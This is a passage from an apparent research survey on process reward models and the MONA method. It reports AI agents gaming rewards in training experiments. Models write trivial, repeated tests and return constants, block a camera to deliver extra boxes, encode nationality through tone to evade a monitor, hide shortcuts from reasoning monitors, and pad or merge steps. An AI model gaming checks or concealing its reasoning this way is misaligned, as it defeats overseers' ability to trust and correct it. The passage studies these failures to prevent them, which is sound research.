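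The source of the labels matters a great deal. ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares many verifiers on ProcessBench, including the paper's own, TIPS.

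| Verifier | Source of supervision | GSM8K problems | Omni-MATH problems | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | Continuations | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| PRM800K PRM, 7B | Human step labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Continuations and a stronger model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, prompted only | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4B | Outcome labels | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
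| o1-mini | None, prompted only | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The verifiers differ in size and base model, so the rows don't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, the first row fits the observation in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* that PRMs up to 2024 typically failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. The table also shows that by 2026 a general model with a suitable prompt could judge steps better than most models trained to judge them.

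### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

Human labels train a process reward model (PRM) to judge whether a step is correct, while the success rates of continuations train it to predict how often a particular model will reach the correct answer from that step.

Suppose a solution contains the error 17 × 4 = 64, but the model that continues it usually notices and corrects this. The continuations may then succeed 90% of the time, although the step is wrong. Continuations from a sound first line on an olympiad problem may succeed only 2% of the time, because the model can rarely finish the problem. Using a better model to continue the solutions would change both success rates without changing either step. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) add in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that the estimated success rate depends on how the continuations are sampled, and that scoring a step by what comes after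 it makes the actual error hard to locate.

Success estimates can still be useful as rewards, depending on their form. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare two forms. The Q-function scores a step by the chance of success after it, if a reference model completes the rest. The advantage subtracts the chance of success before the step, so it measures how much the step improved that chance. They prove that the best policy under the advantage reward is also best for the original task, whichever reference model is used, and that the Q-function can favour a worse policy.

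A two-step task shows the difference between using Q-values and advantages as step rewards. After first step A, the reference model succeeds half the time, but the best second step always succeeds. After first step B, the chance of success is 90% whatever the second step is. Adding up Q-values gives 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 for the best run through A and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for B, so the learner is trained to choose B. With advantages, the intermediate values cancel. If the chance of success at the start is v, the total is (0.5 − v) + (1.0 − 0.5) = 1 − v for the best run through A and 0.9 − v for B, so the learner is correctly trained to choose A.

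### Combining step scores

Choosing between solutions with a PRM requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the two usual rules, the product and the minimum. If a solution has five steps and each scores 0.95, the product is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 and the minimum is 0.95. With twenty such steps, the product falls to 0.36 while the minimum stays at 0.95.

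The rules can therefore rank solutions differently. A five-step solution with four scores of 0.99 and one of 0.60 has a product of 0.58 and a minimum of 0.60. It ranks above the twenty-step solution by product but below it by minimum.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right, the product is the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. But the labels of Uesato and colleagues record whether all the steps so far are correct, so the last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count doubt about an early step again at every later step. The last score is also the natural choice when scores estimate eventual success, because it uses the most information. Fan and colleagues instead discard solutions whose outcome the verifier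 predicts to be wrong, then choose the remaining solution with the highest average step score.

Even a sensible rule for combining step scores gives poor results if the scores are inaccurate. Agrawal and colleagues found that the product of a solution's step scores matched correctness reasonably well on a sample of MATH problems but much less well on harder sets, where many correct solutions scored low. They don't let these scores override the answer check, partly because a model in training can learn to exploit them. Their method uses step scores only when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, since an outcome reward then gives the model nothing to learn from. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got every sampled solution wrong on 46% of MATH problems and 83% of problems in a harder set.

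### Learning step rewards from a total

Outcome labels look like much poorer teaching material than step labels, because one number has to stand in for many. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that, under certain conditions, the loss is modest. They consider a learner with a fixed set of n trajectories, each H steps long. Under process supervision the learner sees the reward r(sₜ, aₜ) for the action aₜ in the state sₜ at every step. Under outcome supervision it sees only the total:

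R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H).

Their method finds the step-reward function whose sums best match the recorded totals, then uses it as if it were a PRM. Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel within a run. For example, the reward could be one point too high at step 3 and one point too low at step 7, leaving the total correct. But if the data contain many runs that pass through the same state between those steps, with different beginnings and endings, the errors can't cancel in all of them, so matching the totals also constrains the partial sums.

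For any policy, the error in its estimated value is then at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ) / n),

where M is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and C measures how well the data cover the policy's behaviour. The number of trajectories needed grows as a power of H instead of exponentially, which is the sense in which outcome supervision is no harder "up to polynomial factors in horizon".

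The theorem requires that the outcome be a sum of step rewards and that the true reward be among the candidates. States must also be Markov, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. C must be small, where C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the data contain that action in that state.

The condition on C is hard to meet for language models. Suppose a task has twenty steps with two options at each, and the data comes from a model that chooses at random. If the state records only the current step number, each option appears in half the runs, and C is 2. If the state is the whole text so far, a particular twenty-step solution appears about once in a million runs, and C is 2²⁰. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this when they apply their analysis to a preference-training method that works token by token.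 Recording the history in the state allows a reward to express more whole-trajectory properties, but it also weakens the guarantee.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out more exactly how much extra data a learner needs when it sees only the total reward for each trajectory. With good coverage, such a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories to get within ε of the best policy, where H is the number of steps. The corresponding lower bound with step rewards is H³/ε². For a twenty-step task, the difference is a factor of about twenty, ignoring constants and logarithms.

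### When every step must succeed

The result changes if the outcome is the product of the step rewards. Suppose each step's reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the outcome is 1 only if every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, even if C is at most 2 and actions have fully predictable effects.

In a simple example, a combination lock has H dials with two positions each and opens only if all of them are right. Random attempts at a twenty-dial lock almost always fail, and a failure gives almost no information about any single dial. By the paper's bound, a learner with only outcome labels needs at least 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) attempts to bring its average shortfall below one eighth. For 37 dials, it needs about 34 billion. With step labels, a single attempt reveals the whole combination, because each dial has only one alternative.

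This is a worst case, in which the learner starts with no idea of the combination. A model that already gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of runs, so the outcomes are far more informative.

A proof is like the lock because one invalid step makes the whole proof invalid. A budget doesn't fit either result neatly. If the label is total spending, it is a sum, and the first theorem can apply. If the label is only "over budget" or "within budget", it depends on a sum but isn't one. Adding the running total to the state makes that label an ordinary reward on the final state, but then the data must cover the relevant totals.

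### Labelling every k-th step

Between step labels and outcome labels lies the option of checking only some steps. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies a learner that sees complete trajectories but gets a correctness label only at every k-th step and at the end. The analysis starts from how quickly evidence about an early step fades. Let Δ² measure how different the states after a good and a bad version of step t are, and let η, a number below one, be the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. To tell the two versions apart from outcomes, with the probabilities of the two kinds of mistake adding up to at most ε, the learner needs at least

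(1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

runs. With Δ² = 0.1, η = 0.9 and a million outcomes, it can assess steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32.

The formula covers two reasons that evidence of an early mistake can fade. Later steps can repair the mistake, in which case it matters little for the outcome. It can also be that later mistakes would have ruined the run anyway, and then the early mistake will matter more as the model improves.

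Extra continuations from the same point help less than independent ones would, because they tend to share errors. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations are worth about five independent ones. This also limits what one can infer from Math-Shepherd's success rates.

An intermediate label shortens the distance between a step and the evidence about it. If evidence fades at a constant rate, spacing the labels evenly is best for the worst-placed step. Four evenly spaced intermediate labels in a 100-step run leave gaps of 20 steps. But to keep the number of required runs manageable as run length H increases, the number of labels must grow almost in proportion to H, as H/log H. Partial labelling therefore avoids less labelling in very long runs than its name suggests.

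The usefulness of an intermediate check also depends on what it examines. In Emadi's model, the check examines the state the run has reached, for example whether everything so far is valid. A label recording only whether step 40 was valid on its own would give no information about steps 21 to 39.

Emadi also warns against rewarding the number of correct steps when every step must be correct. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps out of 100, but it completes all 100 without error only 37% of the time. The probability of a perfect run is the right target but a poor training signal at first. At 95% accuracy per step, its signal is only 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.006 times as strong as that of the step count. Emadi suggests starting with the step count and gradually shifting weight to the perfect run.

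### Verifiers that learn steps from outcomes

Despite the exponential lower bound, verifiers trained only on outcomes have learned to judge steps well. TIPS has a language model reason in writing about a solution, label each step, and predict whether the solution is correct. The model gets a reward of 1 if its prediction about the solution is right and 0 otherwise, so wrong step labels are not directly penalized. After training on 3,200 labelled solutions, the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter version rose from 60.3 to 85.2.

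The bound doesn't rule this out, because the model could already find many of the errors before training. Training on outcomes favours the lines of thought in which it checks carefully, since these more often end in a correct prediction. When Fan and colleagues made a sister model give labels without writing thoughts, its step score rose by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with thoughts. Two earlier outcome-trained methods, rerun on the same model with 197,000 solutions, reached only 45.3 and 41.5.

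A model that predicts outcomes well may still label steps poorly. When training started from a weaker model, outcome accuracy rose quickly, but the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model had found a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions without locating the errors.

Jia, Fang and colleagues met a similar problem with a different design. Their verifier gives each prefix a probability pₜ of containing an error, and they assume that a solution is wrong exactly when some step is wrong. The direct way to train on this assumption is to compare the largest pₜ with the outcome. But the last prefix contains the whole solution, so the verifier learned to judge only there and gave meaningless scores everywhere else. It had turned into an ORM. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average:

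Σ wₜpₜ, with each weight wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ/α).

Every prefix gets some weight, and suspicious ones get the most. The number α controls how evenly the weight is spread. With this change, the verifier was better at finding errors than earlier outcome-trained PRMs.

### Valid steps that add up to a failed solution

A wrong solution doesn't always contain a wrong step. Suppose a shop sells 40 tickets at $6 and 25 at $4, and the problem is to find how much more the $6 tickets brought in. A solution might contain the steps 40 × 6 = 240 and 25 × 4 = 100 and end with "together they brought in $340". Every statement is true, but the question was about the difference, which is $140. Another problem is to find all numbers x with |x − 2| = 5. A solution that covers only the case x ≥ 2 correctly gives x = 7 but misses x = −3. A solution may also consist of twenty lines of correct rearrangements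 of an equation that never get closer to an answer.

Whether a step-level check catches these errors depends on what it tests. Uesato and colleagues' annotators had a reference solution and treated the final answer as a step, so they would mark "340" as a mistake. A proof checker that tests only whether each statement follows from earlier ones would accept all three solutions. Combining the scores differently doesn't help, because none of them reflects the missing case.

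Training a verifier on the assumption that every wrong solution contains a faulty step also teaches it to mark correct steps as faulty. The incomplete solution to |x − 2| = 5 contains only true lines, so if it is labeled "wrong", the verifier has to mark one of those lines as the error.

The early comparisons don't show how common such solutions are. Uesato and colleagues measured the opposite case, in which the answer is right but a step is wrong, and their raters examined only solutions with right answers. Fan and colleagues address the problem in their theory. Let Y be the true step labels, D the true outcome, and S what the verifier represents about the solution before it writes any thoughts. H(D | Y, S) measures how uncertain the outcome remains once Y and S are known. When it is large, a verifier can learn to predict outcomes without learning much about steps. They argue that it is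 small in mathematics and larger for agents, whose failures may come from a missing action, too little evidence or unproductive exploration.

### What carries over to agents

Fan and colleagues' results on agents fit this explanation but don't test it directly. The 4-billion-parameter model that gained 25 points on ProcessBench gained 5.4 points on *AgentProcessBench*, where its accuracy at finding the first bad action reached 49.1%. A larger model gained 17.2 points on one set of agent tasks and lost 3.2 on another. The two benchmarks use different measures, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, and agents' steps may simply be harder to judge.

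Mathematics also allows methods that agents often can't use. A PRM can choose among hundreds of solutions because discarding the rest wastes only computing time. An agent that has already paid suppliers or deleted files can't undo those actions by discarding the run. Estimating a step's value from continuations requires restarting from the same point many times, which is possible in a simulated shop but not with the company's real account.

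In mathematics, people want little more from a solution than a right answer and sound reasoning. In the running example, though, a verifier that learned to estimate success only from how fast the suite runs would give high scores to purchases that sped it up, including the one that took the company over budget.

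## Training experiments in which step rewards produce multi-step reward hacking

In the running example, the agent removes test coverage to make the suite run faster later. Training can teach an agent this kind of strategy even if every step has its own reward and the grader judges every step correctly. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this at Google DeepMind in three small environments and tested a remedy.

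### Choosing early steps for their later rewards

Process supervision gives each step a score, but standard reinforcement learning still maximizes the sum of the scores. If r(sⱼ, aⱼ) is the reward for action aⱼ in state sⱼ, the agent learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ᵀ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ],

where T is the last step, E is the average over the ways the run might continue, and γ, which is at most one, reduces the weight of later rewards. Because of the second term, the agent can gain from an action that scores no better than its alternatives but makes later steps score well.

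Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Valid tests earn 0.1, and the code earns the share of tests it passes. If the tests are thorough and the code passes 70% of them, the total is 0.8. If the tests are trivial and the code passes them all, the total is 1.1. The first step earns 0.1 either way, but an agent trained on the sum learns to write trivial tests.

Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. The agent earns a high total reward by following an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. Here, trivial tests earn nothing extra without code that passes them, and poor code would fail thorough tests. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly.

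Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect because there are more possible sequences than single actions, and because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one, as the trivial tests do.

### Each step's reward plus a forecast

The obvious remedy is to train each step only on its own reward. But then the agent has no reason to do preparatory work that pays off later. MONA therefore adds a forecast by an overseer, who may be a person or a model. The agent learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes

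rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The first term is the step's immediate reward. The second, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the run, which the overseer must make without seeing what the action led to. The researchers cut each recorded run into one-step episodes before updating the model, so nothing earned at step i + 1 or later affects what the model learns about step i.

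A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current state and reward. The current reward includes the overseer's approval, so the agent still gains by making a step look better than it is.

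In the example above, both sets of tests earn 0.1, and under MONA the first step earns no other reward. Training therefore pushes the agent towards neither trivial nor thorough tests, so its choice depends largely on how the model behaved before this training.

### Tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, on short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests, each with an input and its expected output. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash graded each test, giving one point if the input was valid and the output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and nothing otherwise, but it did not grade coverage. In the second step, the model wrote the code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test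 reward had a tenth of the weight of the code reward.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. This left room for improvement, though the researchers believe it also subtly affected what the model explored and learned. They trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using ten random seeds for each. The rewards were identical, and the methods differed only in whether the reward for the code also shaped how the model wrote tests.

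Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved a higher observed reward than MONA, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests not used in training. MONA's code did better on those tests. The model tried the hack under both methods, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

The hack developed gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were writing better code. One problem asked for a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of each word in a text. The ordinary model's tests used only single words and an empty text, while the MONA model's tests included whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary model responded to a sorting problem with the same test written ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. The length penalty slightly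 increased the reward for the hack, since leaving out the sorting call saves eight characters, worth 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary model settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

All ten copies of the sorting test are valid and correct, so even a grader that judged validity perfectly would give them full marks. Rewarding coverage would remove this particular hack, but a developer would have to notice it first. MONA avoided the hack even though its reward ignored coverage, which is strong evidence that the hack came from letting later rewards shape earlier steps.

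### Blocking the camera

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how far ahead the agent optimized. The agent moves on a four-by-four grid and pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then deliver both. Each delivered box adds 1 to the reward, each move subtracts 0.01, and a run lasts at most 50 moves. Delivering the second box always increases the total reward, because the extra moves subtract at most 0.5.

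The approval came from a policy that solves the task as intended and delivers one box, so the overseer's forecasts already reflected the right solution. The experiment tested whether planning further ahead would override them. The agent's horizon, M, is the number of steps it optimizes over. M is 1 in MONA and the length of the run in ordinary reinforcement learning.

With accurate forecasts, the agent with a horizon of M = 1 delivered one box, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. Without forecasts, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it avoided hacking better than with very noisy forecasts.

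The longest safe horizon depends on how complicated the hack is. In a variant where blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes, hacking began at longer horizons when more boxes were needed. In practice, a developer would not know the hack's complexity and would have to choose M cautiously.

Limiting an agent's horizon to M steps also doesn't guarantee that it will avoid every hack longer than M steps. The agent may take the first steps of a hack because they happen to earn high reward for another reason, and then be close enough to the end to plan the rest. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent optimizing for the whole hack.

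Another experiment started a neural-network agent from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior. This is evidence that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reused this environment but replaced the exact forecasts with learned ones. One classifier predicted how likely an action was to belong to intended behavior, another predicted how likely it was to belong to hacking, and the difference between the two predictions served as the approval.

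| Training | Runs with hacking | Runs with intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows summarize data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they are not an independent replication. Only the last row is new, and it comes from a pilot with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The agent in the pilot rarely delivered even one box, so it had little chance to learn how to deliver two. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

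### Approval computed from outcomes

In the third environment, a model summarized each loan application and then decided on it using only the summary. The model was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, which predicted the rewarded decision in this artificial data. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries without triggering the monitor, but it did not learn to do this with MONA.

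The researchers then kept the short horizon but changed the source of the approval. A fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the score of that decision became the approval. The hacking came back. The model in training no longer gained from cooperating with its own later step, but it gained from writing summaries that led the fixed copy to the rewarded decision.

A reward for a single step can therefore create the same incentives as a reward for the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task after the agent's action, and approves the action if it would help them. This is restrictive because the overseer must be able to complete the plan. In a looser method, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without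 observing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this method will often be the right choice, and they used it in their main language-model experiments.

The overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. But traders who noticed the hidden signal in a loan summary might bet that the agent would score well, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward a hack. Basing approval on simulated outcomes moves closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. If the overseer plays out the real run and computes approval from its final reward, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

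By this standard, human judgments of whether a step is sound qualify as approval, but Math-Shepherd's automatic step labels do not, because they score a step by how often continuations from it succeed. The difference probably matters little in school mathematics, where an early line of a solution cannot change the answer key. It matters more for an agent that can influence how others measure its success.

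MONA allows some training on outcomes. In the test-writing experiment, both methods used the share of tests passed to train the code-writing step, but MONA did not use it to train the earlier test-writing step.

The finding also does not count against using outcome checks for audits. The held-out tests were an outcome check, and they exposed the hack because neither model had trained on them. Adding the held-out score to the reward would probably have improved the model's code, but the model would also have begun learning to exploit any flaws in those tests, and the score would no longer have been independent evidence. The same problem arises in a weaker form if a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes the audit.

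### Collecting step rewards without finishing

Training on summed step scores can go wrong even without a plan that spans several steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a language model trained this way on mathematics wrote more and more "thinking" steps without solving the problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a few high-scoring steps can make up for wrong ones when scores are summed. For example, a flawed solution with five steps that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.1 gets 4.6, while a sound solution with three steps that score 0.9 gets only 2.7. To fix this, *Stop Summation* values a solution by its lowest-scoring step, which gives the flawed solution 0.1 and the sound one 0.9.

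Other ways of combining the step scores created other loopholes. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many tiny steps when the reward included the share of correct steps. In a solution with three correct steps and one wrong step, 75% of the steps are correct. Splitting each correct step into nine raises the share to 27 out of 28, or 96%, though the solution is still wrong. When the reward for each step was divided by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into one step, which scored one out of one.

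Each padded step earns its score by itself, so these are not multi-step hacks as Farquhar and colleagues define them, and a short horizon would not remove them. An overseer might remove them by asking whether another thinking step would help, but only if the overseer could see how many there had already been.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar failure in an agent that edits videos. The process reward encouraged good habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. After update 30, the process reward continued to rise while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. The researchers fixed this by reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the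 0.559 from training on the outcome reward alone.

This remedy relies more on outcomes and MONA less, but both can be right because they address different weaknesses. In video editing, the outcome reward exposed a failure that the process reward had encouraged. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for cases where outcome evaluations are imperfect and nobody can be confident of judging the agent's intermediate steps.

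### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of cheating. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

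During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the solution features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80.

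In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This supports the view that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning them, although one comparison between small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

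The incentive resembles the one in the loan experiment. If the reasoning and the solution count as two steps, a model earns the highest total reward by taking the shortcut in the second step and not mentioning it in the first. But a model can hide something even without a penalty for mentioning it. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, yet it still conveyed nationality only through tone. They suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the training began.

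Penalizing only the final answer may not be enough either. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes how such a penalty can also affect the reasoning. A model writes its answer after its reasoning, and innocent-looking reasoning may make an innocent-looking answer more likely. If such answers receive higher rewards, training also reinforces the reasoning that preceded them.

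### Hacks that MONA leaves in place

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not address single-step hacks. In the test-writing environment, the model can cheat in the second step alone by writing code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem. They advise making steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, because single-step hacks are often easier to find. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model that has picked up a tendency to cheat from other training may keep it.

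An overseer can also miss problems that build up gradually. In the running example, an overseer who judges each $40 purchase separately might approve all 14, forecasting each time that the purchase will help speed up the test suite. The agent goes over budget without planning to, so shortening its horizon doesn't prevent the overspending. The overseer would have to include the total spent so far in the forecast.

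The experiments are small. The language-model tasks have two steps, the grid has sixteen squares, and the researchers designed all three environments so that a hack would be possible and would increase the reward. They left another environment out of the main results, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion there. The agents tried several ways of colluding but went back to competing, as they also did under MONA. The main experiments therefore show that step rewards can produce multi-step hacking, but not how often it happens in commercial training.

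### What short-sighted training gives up

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a similar idea before MONA was named and called it process-based supervision. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, at first took the proposal to mean that people would know what an AI was doing because it wrote down each step. He objected that each written step is the product of thinking that nobody can see.

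After a long exchange with Karnofsky, Byrnes came to read the proposal as letting the AI think for hours in ways nobody can follow, as long as it is cut off from the outside world while thinking. The AI then proposes a step, such as sending an email. For a small sample of proposals, an auditor judges how good the step looks before anyone carries it out, and this judgment trains only the thinking since the previous step. The safety comes from never rewarding the AI for what its actions achieved. If it gained money or access it should not have, and this helped with the task, training would not reinforce the behavior.

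Byrnes accepted that this would solve that problem, but a worry remained that an AI trained to plan well during long periods of thinking might acquire goals that extend beyond the next audit. Karnofsky thought this noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes directly. The MONA experiments do not settle the disagreement, because they test what training rewards rather than what goals a very capable system might form.

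Byrnes's stronger objection was that such an AI might be unable to do anything significant. Suppose an AI is designing an airplane and proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. This may be the right question, but an auditor who has not followed the project cannot distinguish it from many similar questions that wouldn't help. The AI's incentive is only to make the proposal look good, whether or not the project succeeds. Requests for information are especially hard to judge, because the auditor doesn't know what information the AI already has.

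One reply is that learning what an overseer prefers differs from imitating the overseer, because people can often recognize a better step than they could have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that the MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for an action equals the total reward the expert would go on to earn after it. But the proof assumes that the approval is accurate, and the auditor in the airplane example lacks the knowledge to approve steps accurately. Overseers can narrow this gap with more effort, for example by commissioning a whole research project before approving a step during training.

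A MONA agent can miss the best plan even when approval is accurate. In the two-step task used earlier to compare Q-values and advantages, approval based on a forecast of how the reference model would finish leads the agent to choose B and succeed 90% of the time. An agent trained on the final result could learn to choose A and always succeed.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move, but when the reward only approximates what people want, a surprising strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a hack. Farquhar and colleagues did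 not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought it was enough to monitor those systems and fix hacks as they appeared. They developed it for later systems whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate.

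## Side-effect penalties computed at each step

MONA depends on an overseer who can forecast what an action will lead to. Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers tried to automate part of that forecast by penalizing an agent at each step for changing things its task did not require it to change. They worked mostly in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, and their agents were reinforcement learners with no language ability. To define the penalty, they had to choose what to compare each step with, and this choice affects which damage the penalty can capture over a whole run.

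In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind give the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room. It should not break a vase on the way, but nobody can list every object it should leave alone. They therefore subtract a general penalty from the reward. If sₜ₊₁ is the state after the agent's action and s′ₜ₊₁ is a baseline state, the agent receives

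r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where d measures how far the first state deviates from the second and β is the weight of the penalty. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, so β must be low enough for the omelette to be worth it. But β must also be high enough that the robot takes a slightly longer route around the vase.

### Two versions of doing nothing

One possible baseline is the agent's starting state, but the world also changes on its own. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. With the starting state as the baseline, agents under two of the three deviation measures took the sushi off the belt, because eating it can't be undone.

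Two other baselines avoid this by replacing some or all of the agent's actions with inaction. The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. At step 40, the initial baseline leaves out all 40 actions, while the stepwise baseline leaves out only the fortieth.

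The difference shows up when the agent's job is to prevent something. In another gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so under the initial baseline an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With most of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt to break, which they call offsetting. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized at most once for moving the vase, and afterwards the intact vase is part of the baseline. With all the penalties that used this baseline, the agent left the vase off the belt.

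### Relative reachability

The penalty also needs a measure of deviation. A simple one is how hard it is for the agent to get back to the baseline state. But then every irreversible action costs the maximum, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many states have become harder to reach:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

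Here |S| is the number of possible states, and R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in s and 0 if it can never get there. In the discounted version, it falls as s takes longer to reach. Only losses in reachability count, because the formula replaces any gain with zero.

In the gridworld used to test this, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, from where the agent can push it back. Either way, the agent can't restore the exact starting state, since it ends up on the other side of the box. The simple measure therefore penalizes both paths equally, and the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability penalizes the corner path more, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere.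 With this measure, the agent took the longer path under all three baselines.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its real one. The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn each auxiliary reward:

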